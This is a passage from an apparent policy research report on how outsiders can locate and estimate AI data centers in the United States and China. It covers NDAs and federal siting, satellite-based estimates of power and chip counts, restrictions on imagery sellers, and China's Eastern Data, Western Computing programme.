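Companies have also started to give up NDAs voluntarily. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using them with local governments, and Amazon followed in October, days after Democrats on a congressional committee questioned the practice. OpenAI made a similar promise in November but kept narrow protections for confidential business information. Saxena points out that these promises do not always cover partners and contractors. OpenAI's Wisconsin project, for example, still relies on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

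### Federal land and security exemptions

Local siting seems to be getting more open, but national security concerns could reverse that. The developers and officials who defended NDAs in these disputes gave commercial reasons and did not argue that publicity would help an attacker. If the federal government feared an attack, it could put data centers on federal or military land, where counties usually have little say over zoning. Federal agencies can also refuse requests for classified records and confidential business information.

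So far, sites on federal land have not necessarily been secret. In July 2025 the Department of Energy announced that it would invite companies to build AI data centers at four of its sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Public databases are a poor guide to government-only facilities, though, because the most secret ones would be the least likely to appear in them.

CBS News' *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities* reported that the federal government has also tried to speed up permits for data centers. Faster decisions could leave residents less time to study an application. But many states have their own environmental reviews, and faster federal air permitting does not automatically change those reviews, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation.

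### What stays hidden after a site is known

The new state laws will probably reveal little about the AI work inside data centers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reviewed 473 bills from the 2026 sessions, of which 47 had succeeded by the end of July. Bernard found that state legislators were much more interested in data centers as physical installations than in what companies use them for. Towns need to know how much water a site will use, but they have little reason to ask which model is being trained there.

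Epoch AI finds that AI developers' deals to rent specific sites from cloud companies are often secret, so the public often can't tell who uses a site. In one edition of its database, Epoch could not identify the user of about a quarter of the sites.

A list of users also does not show how the site's chips are divided among them. At Colossus 2, for example, any of the three listed users could have most of the chips or only a few. The division matters to anyone estimating how much computing power a particular AI developer controls.

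Outsiders usually have to infer which chips a site contains. Epoch starts with estimates of which chips each company owns and assumes they go into use about three months after sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's own chips. This method is reasonable for a company as a whole but less reliable for a single site, since a company may send its newest chips to one campus and older ones to another.

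Companies rarely have to say where they train a particular model. SpaceX's disclosure about Grok-5 was unusual, and such statements can quickly go out of date because a company can move its next training run to another site without applying for a permit.

NDAs and shell companies mostly delay the discovery of a site, often until shortly before construction. A contract between a cloud company and an AI developer can stay secret for as long as the site runs, because no later hearing or permit will require either company to reveal it. The secrecy of local deals would do little to stop a foreign government from listing large American sites, but the government could not learn from that list where a company was training its newest model.

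## What can satellite images show in either country?

Satellites can photograph sites in both China and the United States without either government's consent, and outsiders can usually buy the images. Permits, lawsuits and stock-market filings, by contrast, reveal a site only where the law calls for them. But analysts have learned to interpret satellite images mostly at American sites, where they could check their conclusions against documents.

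### Coarse images and fine ones

The free images come mainly from Sentinel-2, a satellite mission in the European Union's Copernicus programme. At their sharpest, each pixel covers 10 metres by 10 metres, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). That is sharp enough to show a developer clearing land, putting up buildings and finishing roofs. New images arrive often, and Epoch AI uses them to date each stage of construction. A data hall hundreds of metres long stands out, but the equipment around it is too small to identify.

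Commercial images can have pixels 30 centimetres across or smaller, so more than a thousand fit inside one Sentinel-2 pixel. At that resolution analysts can count the fans on a cooling unit, and Epoch needs that count to estimate a site's power. Customers can buy an existing picture or pay for a satellite to take a new one. The Federation of American Scientists reports prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars in all. A research institute can afford that for a few dozen sites, but not to search a whole country.

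### Finding a site and recognising it

Analysts therefore need a rough location before they start. When Epoch's researchers looked for Amazon's Mississippi data centers, they started with Madison County. They scanned a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, they found buildings that could have been data centers, and the design matched that of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

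The search worked because the researchers knew which county to search and had an example of what to look for. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could reliably find large data centers without knowing where to look, since the buildings may be too generic. Software might eventually search whole countries, but it would need many example images and would have to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. For now, satellites offer little help in finding a site like Z.ai's unless someone first narrows down the location.

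The main building is usually the largest one around, with a flat, pale roof. Many warehouses fit the same description. If only trucks and loading areas line the walls, the building probably is a warehouse. Epoch looks for three kinds of equipment that together distinguish a data center:

| Equipment | Why a data center has it | What it looks like from above |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat | Rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof |
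| Backup generators | The grid may fail | Rows of plain rectangular units, sometimes with exhaust stacks |
| Substation | The site needs a grid connection | In the United States, a grey slab with boxes and cables |

An analyst trained on American sites could misread the substation at a Chinese one. Chinese developers often put it inside a rectangular building, so satellite images show only a roof with cables coming out. The Federation of American Scientists lists ordinary reasons for this, such as noise, heat and a more compact type of switchgear, and found that hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates also use indoor substations. They are therefore not necessarily an attempt to hide anything. Cooling equipment and generators still help to identify a Chinese site, but the roof hides equipment that would give a rough idea of the site's power supply.

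### From cooling units to chips

Epoch estimates a site's power from its cooling because the two have to match: a company that installs more computers must also remove more heat. It collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The calculation is then short:

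IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment removes along with heat from the computers.

A permit for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the most important part of this calculation, the capacity of the cooling units. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model used these features to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. The permit gave the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 3 gallons a minute to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or about 211.7 MW, which differs from the estimate by less than 1%.

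To get from power to chips, Epoch divides again:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of each server, such as ordinary processors and memory. The IT overhead is the 14% that Epoch adds for the network and storage. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's performance relative to an H100 gives the site's capacity in H100-equivalents.

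This second calculation depends on the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. Suppose a building has 200 MW of IT power and its chips draw 1,000 watts each. With a combined overhead of 1.74, a figure Epoch uses for many servers, each chip accounts for 1,740 watts, so the building can power about 115,000 chips. That would provide 57,000 H100-equivalents if each chip does half the work of an H100, or 287,000 if each does two and a half times the work, and the building could look identical from above in both cases.

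When Epoch AI does not know which chips a site uses, it infers them from what the owner has bought. This is harder when the owner is uncertain, as at the VNET site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Epoch's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the site at 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images show that the ninth building has all its chillers and lacks only its roof, and the pace of earlier buildings suggests that it will be running by the end of 2026. The images are good evidence for the progress of construction, reasonable evidence for the 221 MW, and much weaker evidence for the 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's cost figure of $8.4 billion is not evidence of what was spent in Ulanqab, because Epoch multiplied the 221 MW by the $38 billion per gigawatt it assumes for every site.

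### How far off can the estimates be?

The Omaha result is better than analysts should usually expect. According to manufacturers' specifications, a unit's true capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch has not seen errors that large. In two cases it obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it compared the model's estimate with another figure, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, the estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure.

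But these comparisons only partly test the model, because Epoch adjusted it to fit the reference data after finding larger errors at first. A better test would use new sites whose true power Epoch learned only after publishing its estimates. Epoch's usual margin, a factor of 1.4, is more cautious. For the Ulanqab site, it gives a likely range of about 158 to 309 MW, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside that range.

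An analyst can count a site's cooling units correctly and still get its power use wrong by misidentifying them. Epoch first mistook the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, like those in Omaha, and calculated 1.5 GW. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. Blowing air over hot pipes removes heat less efficiently than evaporating water, so the formula for towers overestimated each unit's capacity. Epoch caught the mistake because the building was far too small to use that much power. A similar mistake that doubled an estimate from 100 MW to 200 MW would be much harder to notice, since both figures are plausible.

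Analysts usually catch such errors by checking documents, and most of the documents are American. A permit confirmed the cooling capacity in Omaha, and Epoch could compare six estimates for Abilene from different sources. Cooling equipment works by the same physics in China, so the method should work there when the equipment is a familiar type. It is less certain that the error would stay within a factor of 1.4, because Epoch's database consists mostly of American sites and an analyst who misread an unfamiliar Chinese design might have no permit to correct the mistake.

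### Checking what companies announce

Even without permits, analysts can compare images with a company's own statements. The Federation of American Scientists did this in a 2026 study of two sites, one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and one in Memphis. The author, a trained imagery analyst, had helped annotate satellite images for Epoch, so the study is not an independent test of Epoch's methods. Its main contribution is to compare announcements with construction at the Ajman site.

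Khazna, a large data center company in the region, had announced a site with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. The study followed it from bare ground in May 2024 to a nearly finished roof 18 months later:

| Date | What Khazna announced | What images showed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Construction had begun, and the site would run by the third quarter of 2025 | A marked-out perimeter and disturbed ground |
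| April 2025 | The steel structures were complete, and the first phase would be finished in December 2026 | Foundations still unfinished on 3 April |
| August 2025 | | Steel frame only nearing completion |
| November 2025 | | Roof well advanced |

The April image was taken 18 days before Khazna's announcement, but that gap does not explain the discrepancy, because images from late May and June show builders still laying material over the foundations. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna's first schedule was also ambitious, allowing 15 months for a kind of project that usually takes 18 to 30.

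All the images of Ajman came from Google Earth and Copernicus, so the check didn't require buying images or getting cooperation from Khazna or the local government. That is encouraging for anyone studying China. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite monitoring particularly for less transparent countries, and names China, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. It also proposes using satellite images to help verify future international agreements on AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency uses them to check on nuclear facilities. But Khazna had publicised the Ajman site, and plenty of pictures of it were available. The study shows that outsiders can check claims about a site they have already located, which is easier than finding one that its owner has never announced.

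The study used satellite images to identify equipment at Colossus 1 in Memphis. It counted 12 gas turbines in October 2025, three fewer than the county had approved. The earlier pictures that revealed 35 turbines were taken from an aeroplane, although the author argues that satellite images could have revealed them too. The study's estimates of the site's power were rougher. Those based on cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The study also inferred that a new substation could supply about 150 MW, because it was roughly as large as another whose planned capacity the city utility had published. This matched the utility's plan to deliver an additional 150 MW. An analyst in China could make the same kind of comparison only if the substations stood in the open and a utility had published the capacity of one of them.

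The study cites two researchers who are more sceptical about satellites, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to establish from images. The author concedes that satellites cannot see chips, but defends images as a way to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. These positions overlap. Ajman supports the use of images to verify construction, while the range of 200 to 500 MW at Colossus supports the sceptics by showing how broad an estimate can be.

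### What satellites miss

Images are most informative while a site is growing. The Federation of American Scientists notes that exposed foundations may show how many rows of computers a company plans to install. Once the roof and cooling are in place, the outside changes little. Cars in the car park show little more than that staff have come to work. Images rarely show whether a site is training models or answering customers' questions, or whose models it runs.

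Heat might at least show whether a finished building is running. Epoch sometimes checks this with thermal images from drones, but flying a drone near a site is much harder to arrange in a rival country. Thermal satellites avoid that problem. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, can take thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The study suggests that this resolution would probably be enough to see useful detail in buildings and other infrastructure, but it did not test that.

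Epoch cannot yet use its cooling model to estimate the power of data centers that have no obvious fans outside. A standard Amazon data center has this design, and it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, so this limitation may matter less for the newest and largest sites.

Small and obscure sites are a more lasting problem. A company can put a modest data center in an existing office or industrial building that looks like its neighbours, and news reports may never mention it. Epoch warns that many sites of less than 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity. The largest sites are easier to spot and more likely to attract attention, so a satellite-based list will give a better picture of a country's biggest campuses than of its total capacity,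 especially if the country spreads its chips over many places.

Satellite images also don't show plans. If a developer has not cleared the land for its next ten buildings, only documents or statements can reveal that it intends to build them. Once a plan is known, images can help check whether it is on schedule. Epoch used them to follow the second phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin, where Microsoft paused construction in January 2025. Where no permits are online, outsiders have to wait for visible changes on the ground, so they learn about a site's future size later than they would from a typical American permit application.

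### When sellers withhold images

The host country cannot stop a foreign satellite from taking pictures, but the seller or its government can stop the public from getting them. This happened on an unusual scale after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet Labs, an American company, has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land every day. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on 6 March the company began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days, then extended the delay to 14 days and the area to all of Iran. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) reports that Planet told customers it did not want adversaries to use its images to target allied forces and civilians.

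In April, Planet indefinitely stopped releasing images of the region, except case by case, after the American government asked it to. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* reported that Vantor, its main American competitor, had received no such request but was limiting who could order or buy images of parts of the Middle East. By early July, Planet had restored access to almost 800 places in Iran, but restrictions continued in most of the region, according to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026). Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that restrictions still affected Gaza and southern Lebanon on 30 November.

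Free images were also affected. In October 2026 the investigative group Bellingcat found that Sentinel images of Gaza, Israel and some neighbouring areas had been arriving about 24 hours later than usual since March. Libnanews reported that the European Commission then confirmed that it restricted some images but would not say which places were affected.

The American government could go further and order companies to withhold images. Since 1992 American operators of imaging satellites have needed a licence that gives officials this power on national security grounds. The power, known as shutter control, has never been formally used, and rules revised in 2020 limit any restriction to the smallest area and shortest time necessary. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on space policy, fears that Planet's voluntary restrictions will set a precedent. In *'It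 probably will start a precedent'* she said that Planet appeared to be the first company to withhold images of so large a region.

None of these restrictions was aimed at American or Chinese data centers, and a short delay would do little to conceal one. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay was enough to solve the targeting problem in the Iran war. Troops and ships move in that time, but a year-old image still shows where a data center is. An indefinite restriction would do more harm to public knowledge, because outsiders could no longer follow construction or update their estimates of a site's power.

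American restrictions on satellite images of American data centers would affect journalists and researchers more than the Chinese government. They would have much less effect on any government that has its own satellites or a friendly supplier. During the war, the Chinese company MizarVision published images of American military activity, and in May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran.

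## Where is China putting its AI data centers, and who decides?

The Chinese government has named ten areas where it wants companies to build large data centers, under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing (东数西算). Analysts need a rough location to find a site in satellite images, and this public list partly provides it. Provinces and cities compete for the projects by offering cheap power and land, and companies choose among them.

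### Eight hubs and ten zones

The programme's founding document is the Chinese government's *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, a plan for national computing hubs. According to Liu (2021), a researcher at the Japanese financial group Mizuho, it was adopted on 24 May 2021 and published two days later. The plan named eight hubs, each a province or a group of neighbouring provinces and cities, and left the choice of smaller areas within them for later.

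The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, made that choice with other agencies. It announced the plans for Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou in December 2021 and added the other four hubs in February 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China plans four more data center mega clusters*. The state news agency Xinhua reported that this completed the national layout, and an NDRC official compared the programme to the canals that carry water from southern China to the north.

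Each hub contains one or two designated zones, which Chinese planners call clusters. The list below follows Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告*, a study of the zones by Tsinghua University and a research centre in Horinger:

| Hub | Designated zones | Main role in the 2021 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Serve the region's own users |
| Yangtze River Delta | Delta demonstration zone (parts of Shanghai, Suzhou and Jiaxing), Wuhu | Serve the region's own users |
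| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Serve the region's own users |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Serve the region's own users |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger, which includes data center parks in Ulanqab | Take less urgent work from the whole country |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Take less urgent work from the whole country |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Take less urgent work from the whole country |
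| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Take less urgent work from the whole country |

The programme is less western than its name suggests. Six of the ten zones are in hubs with many local users, and some are close to the largest eastern cities. *Mapping China's inland data centers*, by sinocities, points out that Zhangjiakou borders Beijing and that Ulanqab is less than two hours from the capital by fast train.

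The 2021 plan assigns work to locations by how long a user can wait. Data centers inside cities handle tasks that can tolerate a delay of only about 10 milliseconds, such as high-frequency trading. The zones can take tasks that tolerate up to 20 milliseconds, such as video calls and running trained AI models for users. The four hubs in the bottom half of the table give priority to work with no such deadline, such as backups and offline analysis. Training a large AI model also suits these hubs, because no user is waiting for each step.

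The government later set a target for the hubs to receive more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). This is less demanding than it sounds because the hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where new data centers presumably count too. In July 2024 the government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a plan to cut data centers' energy use and emissions, repeated the target and called for the layout to become a "rigid constraint". It also required new data centers in the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025.

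### How the state steers companies

Energy quotas are one of the government's stronger tools. Authorities limit how much energy a region may use, and a large data center needs a share of the allowance. Under the 2021 plan, provinces are to manage the quotas for their zones centrally, and qualifying projects inside the zones are to receive help getting a quota. The city of Ulanqab helps data centers that serve the whole country apply for a separate national or regional quota and gives them priority for land.

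Officials also review a project's expected energy use, and the 2024 plan makes the use of renewable power an important part of that review. The plan directs local authorities to speed up the review and ensure enough electricity only for AI data centers that belong to the state's national AI plan.

Cheap electricity matters because data centers use so much of it. China Mobile's AI data center in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, spent about 290 million yuan on electricity in 2025, more than 70% of its operating costs, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Li and colleagues report that electricity in Horinger cost 0.32 yuan (less than five US cents) per kilowatt-hour at the end of 2023, the lowest price of any zone, partly because of government subsidies. Under the 2024 plan, regions were supposed to scrap the discounts they had created for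 energy-intensive industries, but Fortune (2026) reports that some provinces still halve electricity costs for certain data centers.

Provinces can also make it more expensive to build elsewhere. Under the Gansu provincial government's *关于支持全国一体化算力网络国家枢纽节点(甘肃)建设运营的若干措施* (2022), large new data centers in Gansu should go to Qingyang, and cities and counties should not offer land or tax benefits to data centers outside that zone. The rule defines a large data center as one with at least 3,000 standard racks (a unit of 2.5 kW), or 7.5 MW. Any site large enough to matter in a comparison with the American campuses would be far above that threshold.

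The central government has become more involved as construction has grown. South China Morning Post's *China mandates more domestic AI chips for data centres* reports that more than 500 new data center projects were announced in 2023 and 2024. Large projects now need national approval before construction can begin, according to the research firm BloombergNEF, cited in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*. In July 2026, Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* relayed rumors of further guidance to restrict the kinds of data centers that local governments may build. These measures suggest that local officials do not always follow Beijing's plans for where to build.

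Companies had a good deal of influence over these locations. China Telecom began work on a data center in Horinger in 2011, Guizhou started trying to attract the industry in 2013, and Alibaba opened a large facility near Zhangjiakou in 2016. In these places, the programme gave national support to choices that companies and provinces had already made. Under the Chinese government's later plan for greener data centers, *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, the market is meant to lead, with guidance from the government.

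Companies also build outside the ten zones. Datong, in Shanxi province, is not one of them, but sinocities found a very large facility near there that belongs to Chindata, which earns most of its revenue from ByteDance. Xinjiang is not a hub either, but the Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) encourages companies to help build a computing base there to serve Chongqing, with clusters of at least 10,000 chips. An analyst who searched only the ten zones would miss some large sites.

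### The reasons officials give

Officials mostly talk about energy and land. Sun Wei of the NDRC told Xinhua in 2022 that most of China's data centers were in the east, where shortages of both threatened their growth, while the west had plenty of renewable power. Western wind and solar farms sometimes produce more electricity than the region can use, and data centers built nearby can buy the surplus. The government's energy plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this approach. It coordinates large renewable energy bases with the computing hubs, according to MLex's *China's five-year energy plan backs AI integration, green power for data centers* (2026), and Che and Baptista report that it supports direct connections between green power and data centers.

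Data centers use less energy for cooling in a cool climate. Li and colleagues report that Zhangbei, a county in the Zhangjiakou zone, has an average temperature of 2.6°C, and that data centers there can cool their servers with outside air on more than 300 days a year.

The government also hopes that data centers will help poorer regions catch up. China Daily (2022), a state newspaper, presented the programme as support for less developed areas with plenty of renewable energy. At an industry event in May 2021, an NDRC official called the hubs "new drivers of economic growth" (Chinese government, 2021). Local officials in Ulanqab or Qingyang have an obvious reason to want the investment, whatever Beijing's reasons are.

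Neither the 2021 plan nor the 2024 plan gives protection from attack as a reason for the choice of locations. The 2021 plan lists security as a principle, but this means secure networks, reliable data centers and protection of personal information, with measures such as encryption and detection of sensitive data leaks. Security has a similar meaning in a later industry ministry campaign. *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology*, CSET's translation of the campaign notice, includes intelligent monitoring and maintenance robots among the security measures, to keep computing centers running reliably.

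Several state-owned banks have put disaster recovery centers in Horinger so that they can keep operating if their main data centers fail. This is the closest thing to evidence that China chose sites to protect data centers from attack, but banks would want backups against fires, floods and power cuts even if China had no rivals. The government could also have a military reason that it keeps secret, but the economic reasons are strong enough to explain the programme without one. Officials have also published the names of the zones, which suggests they aren't trying to hide the data centers from an enemy.

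### What had moved by 2026

More than half of China's planned data center capacity is now in the north and northwest, according to BloombergNEF's September 2026 analysis. BloombergNEF expects the region to overtake the established eastern centers as the country's largest source of computing capacity by 2028. Both the share and the forecast cover all data centers, not just those for AI. DeepSeek and Z.ai are each building sites of a gigawatt or more in the region, according to the Bloomberg article published in The Star. No location has been published for Z.ai's site, so this narrows the search only to an area the size of several large countries.

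Ulanqab, a city of fewer than 2 million people, is the best example of the boom. By the end of 2025 it had attracted 84 data center projects, most of them for AI, with a total investment of more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), according to Caixin Global's *How a windswept city in North China became an AI powerhouse* (2026). The companies involved include Alibaba, Huawei, Apple and DeepSeek. These totals cover projects at different stages, so they are a poor measure of how much is running.

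Electricity use is a better guide, because empty buildings consume little. Ulanqab's data centers used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 MW and 85% more than a year earlier, according to local statistics bureau figures cited by Caixin Global. Colossus 2 in Memphis, one of the largest American sites, has 1,246 MW of IT power and might draw a similar amount on its own once fully in use.

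In *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*, Chen quotes a larger claim from local boosters, that data centers there can save 5 billion yuan a year on electricity compared with data centers of the same scale in other cities. If this refers to all the city's data centers, which would use about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year at the rate of early 2026, the saving would be more than 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, nearly twice the entire price that Li and colleagues found in Horinger. It is credible that data centers save money on electricity in Ulanqab, but the 5 billion yuan figure is probably based on much larger data centers than the city has now.

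Official capacity figures suggest that the Horinger zone has attracted most of Inner Mongolia's computing. China Daily reports that the province had 315,000 petaflops of computing power as of May 2026, about a seventh of the national total. The zone, including Ulanqab, had 291,000 of those, or 92%. (A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second, but the number of operations a chip can perform depends on the number format, so these figures can't simply be converted to H100-equivalents.)

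Qingyang, in Gansu, has also grown since 2024, when sinocities considered it one of the smaller zones. By the end of 2025 its stated AI computing capacity had passed 100,000 petaflops, and the provincial government wants the zone's total capacity to exceed 150,000 in 2026, according to Hu and Ma (2026). The growth may be real, but a figure in a government work report doesn't measure how many of the chips are in use.

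### Why much capacity stays near eastern cities

Most existing data centers in China are near big cities, mainly on the eastern seaboard, and companies rarely abandon a working building for a better location. BloombergNEF forecasts that the north and northwest will have only about a third of the country's active capacity in 2030. The firm still ranks the Yangtze River Delta first for competitiveness, mostly for advantages such as its network connections, although high electricity prices and energy quotas will limit its growth.

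Delay is one reason for companies to stay in the east, but its importance is easy to exaggerate. Li and colleagues report a delay of about 10 milliseconds between Horinger and Beijing, well within the 2021 plan's limit for running AI models. A self-driving car may need a faster response, but someone using a chatbot would not notice the difference. The cost of moving large amounts of data may be a bigger obstacle. The 2021 plan aimed to cut long-distance transmission fees, which suggests planners thought the fees were discouraging companies from moving west.

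Operators also benefit from being close to customers. Data centers in Wujiang, a district of Suzhou, take overflow demand from Shanghai and serve companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Operators there can presumably recruit engineers more easily than on the grasslands of Inner Mongolia.

Eastern cities have reason to keep their data centers, because moving them west would mean losing output and tax revenue. In a 2022 newspaper interview, Wang Jiandong, an official at the State Information Center, a government think tank, proposed that eastern and western cities share the output and revenue (Yang and He 2022, *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*). The government's 2024 plan again encouraged eastern and western regions to form pairs and improve how they divided the benefits, which suggests that their incentives were still not aligned.

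### Empty racks

China had unused data centers in the west before the programme began. Wang said in the same interview that reducing vacancies in central and western regions was one of its original purposes. The usual measure is occupancy, the share of a data center's racks that are in use. Li and colleagues collected figures for the end of 2023 from official statistics and interviews with governments and operators:

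| Place | Standard racks | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | 87,000 | 89.6% |
| Zhangbei, Hebei | 79,000 | 85% |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 38,000 | 67.5% |
| Horinger New Area, Inner Mongolia | 177,000 | 60.9% |
| Gui'an, Guizhou | 153,000 | 58% |

The national target for the end of 2023 was 60%, so Gui'an missed it and Horinger only just met it. But Zhongwei, one of the most remote zones, had the highest occupancy of the five, and the study also found low occupancy in Shaoguan, near Guangzhou. Distance from the coast is therefore not a good predictor of whether a data center will stand empty. (These five places had the highest overall scores in the study, and Horinger, where one of the two research centres that produced it is based, came first.)

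The unused racks in Horinger and Gui'an total about 330 MW of capacity across 30 data center projects. That is a lot of wasted investment, but the capacity may not be usable for AI. A standard 2.5 kW rack has about enough power for one of the GB200 processors at Colossus 2, including its share of the server. Operators of older halls may have to replace the power and cooling equipment before installing many AI chips.

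A more recent example shows that low occupancy may be temporary. In November 2025, the Guiyang Evening News (2025) reported that a Gui'an data center of the State Power Investment Corporation, a state-owned energy company, had filled 35% of its 1,450 racks. The company was still closing its computer rooms elsewhere in China and expected the move to raise occupancy to 70% by the end of 2026. Because this is a corporate data center, its occupancy is weak evidence about demand for AI.

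Occupancy also doesn't measure how heavily the computers are used, since a rack full of idle chips counts as occupied and the chips in a half-empty hall may run day and night. Chongqing's 2026 plan still calls for a significant increase in the use of general-purpose computing, the kind that runs ordinary software, which suggests overcapacity remains a problem there, at least outside AI. Electricity use in Ulanqab rose 85% in a year, so companies there seem to be switching on much of what they build.

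Beijing has tried to stop local governments from adding to the surplus. Under the 2024 plan, a city whose data centers have been open for at least a year and are less than half full should not plan large new ones. BloombergNEF still sees a risk of overcapacity like that in other Chinese industries, because official encouragement can lead many places to build at once.

### What Beijing can see

In May 2025, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told leading technology companies that the government would supervise their AI data centers and chips more closely. The report relied on two people involved in the conversations. Officials wanted new data centers in specific locations where authorities could better see what happened inside. Companies that built elsewhere would wait longer for licences, which could delay projects by Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. According to Newsquawk's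 summary dated 15 May, *China tightens control over AI Data Centers, according to The Information* (2025), the aim is to make sure that data centers are fully used, which fits Beijing's concern about empty racks.

The 2021 plan calls for a system to monitor data centers' energy use, and the 2024 plan tells provincial authorities to survey how much energy data centers consume and how efficient their main equipment is. An official with access to this data would have much of the information that outsiders get from air permits and utility filings in the United States. But the 2024 plan does not tell the authorities to publish what they find, so the Chinese government can have detailed records of a site when foreigners know only which city it is in.

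### A national computing network

The government wants to connect the hubs so that users can draw on data centers in different places as a common supply. In *深入实施“东数西算”工程 促进各类各区域算力资源一体化调运* (2024), an interview that the Ewenki Autonomous Banner government republished, the National Data Administration compared the hubs' computing power to a reservoir. A company in Shanghai could submit a job to a dispatch platform, which would find free chips in Gansu or Inner Mongolia and send the job there.

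A platform can send a whole job to a single data center and return the result. Splitting one large training run between Gansu and Inner Mongolia would be much harder, because the chips work best close together. The network could therefore reduce idle capacity without giving China a single enormous computer.

The Chinese government has an ambitious schedule for connecting the country's computing resources. Its action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for common standards by 2026 and links between the publicly available computing resources of leading providers. By 2028, publicly available computing should be broadly connected across the country, and users should be able to find and get it on demand. In May 2026, China's cabinet gave computing networks the same status as water and electricity, according to a Chinese news report cited in Dialogue Earth's *China includes AI and computing infrastructure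 in latest energy plans*. That month, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia and urged faster progress with Chinese hardware and software, according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026).

There is much less evidence of what the network can already do. At the end of 2023, a dispatch center in Guizhou could assign 770 petaflops from across the province, less than the 1,005 petaflops in Gui'an's main data center park alone. Li and colleagues do not report how much of the 770 petaflops customers used. Chongqing aims to have 100,000 petaflops of AI computing available for dispatch by 2027. In September 2025, the state think tank CAICT acknowledged in its *算力经济发展研究报告* that China's market for computing services was still at an early stage and that its overall design was incomplete.

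If the network works as planned, outsiders will find it even harder to identify who is using a Chinese data center, because a developer could move its work between provinces through a dispatch platform. The platform's operators would have a record of each job, which the Chinese government could request.

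## How much can outsiders learn about individual Chinese sites?

Outsiders can follow some large Chinese data centers building by building. For others, which may be several times larger, they have little more than a company name and an unnamed source's claims. This is partly due to secrecy, but local governments also leave some information unpublished for ordinary reasons, and some of what they do publish goes unread.

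### Why less is public

Chinese developers, like American ones, need official approval for their projects, so much of the paperwork exists. Foreigners have difficulty finding it because publication varies from place to place, as Epoch AI notes. Some documents do become public. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* drew on investment approvals, tenders and company filings from the western deserts. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), Bloomberg's later report on DeepSeek's plans mentioned a list of approved projects in Ulanqab that a third party had compiled. But a researcher can't count on finding such a document for a particular site.

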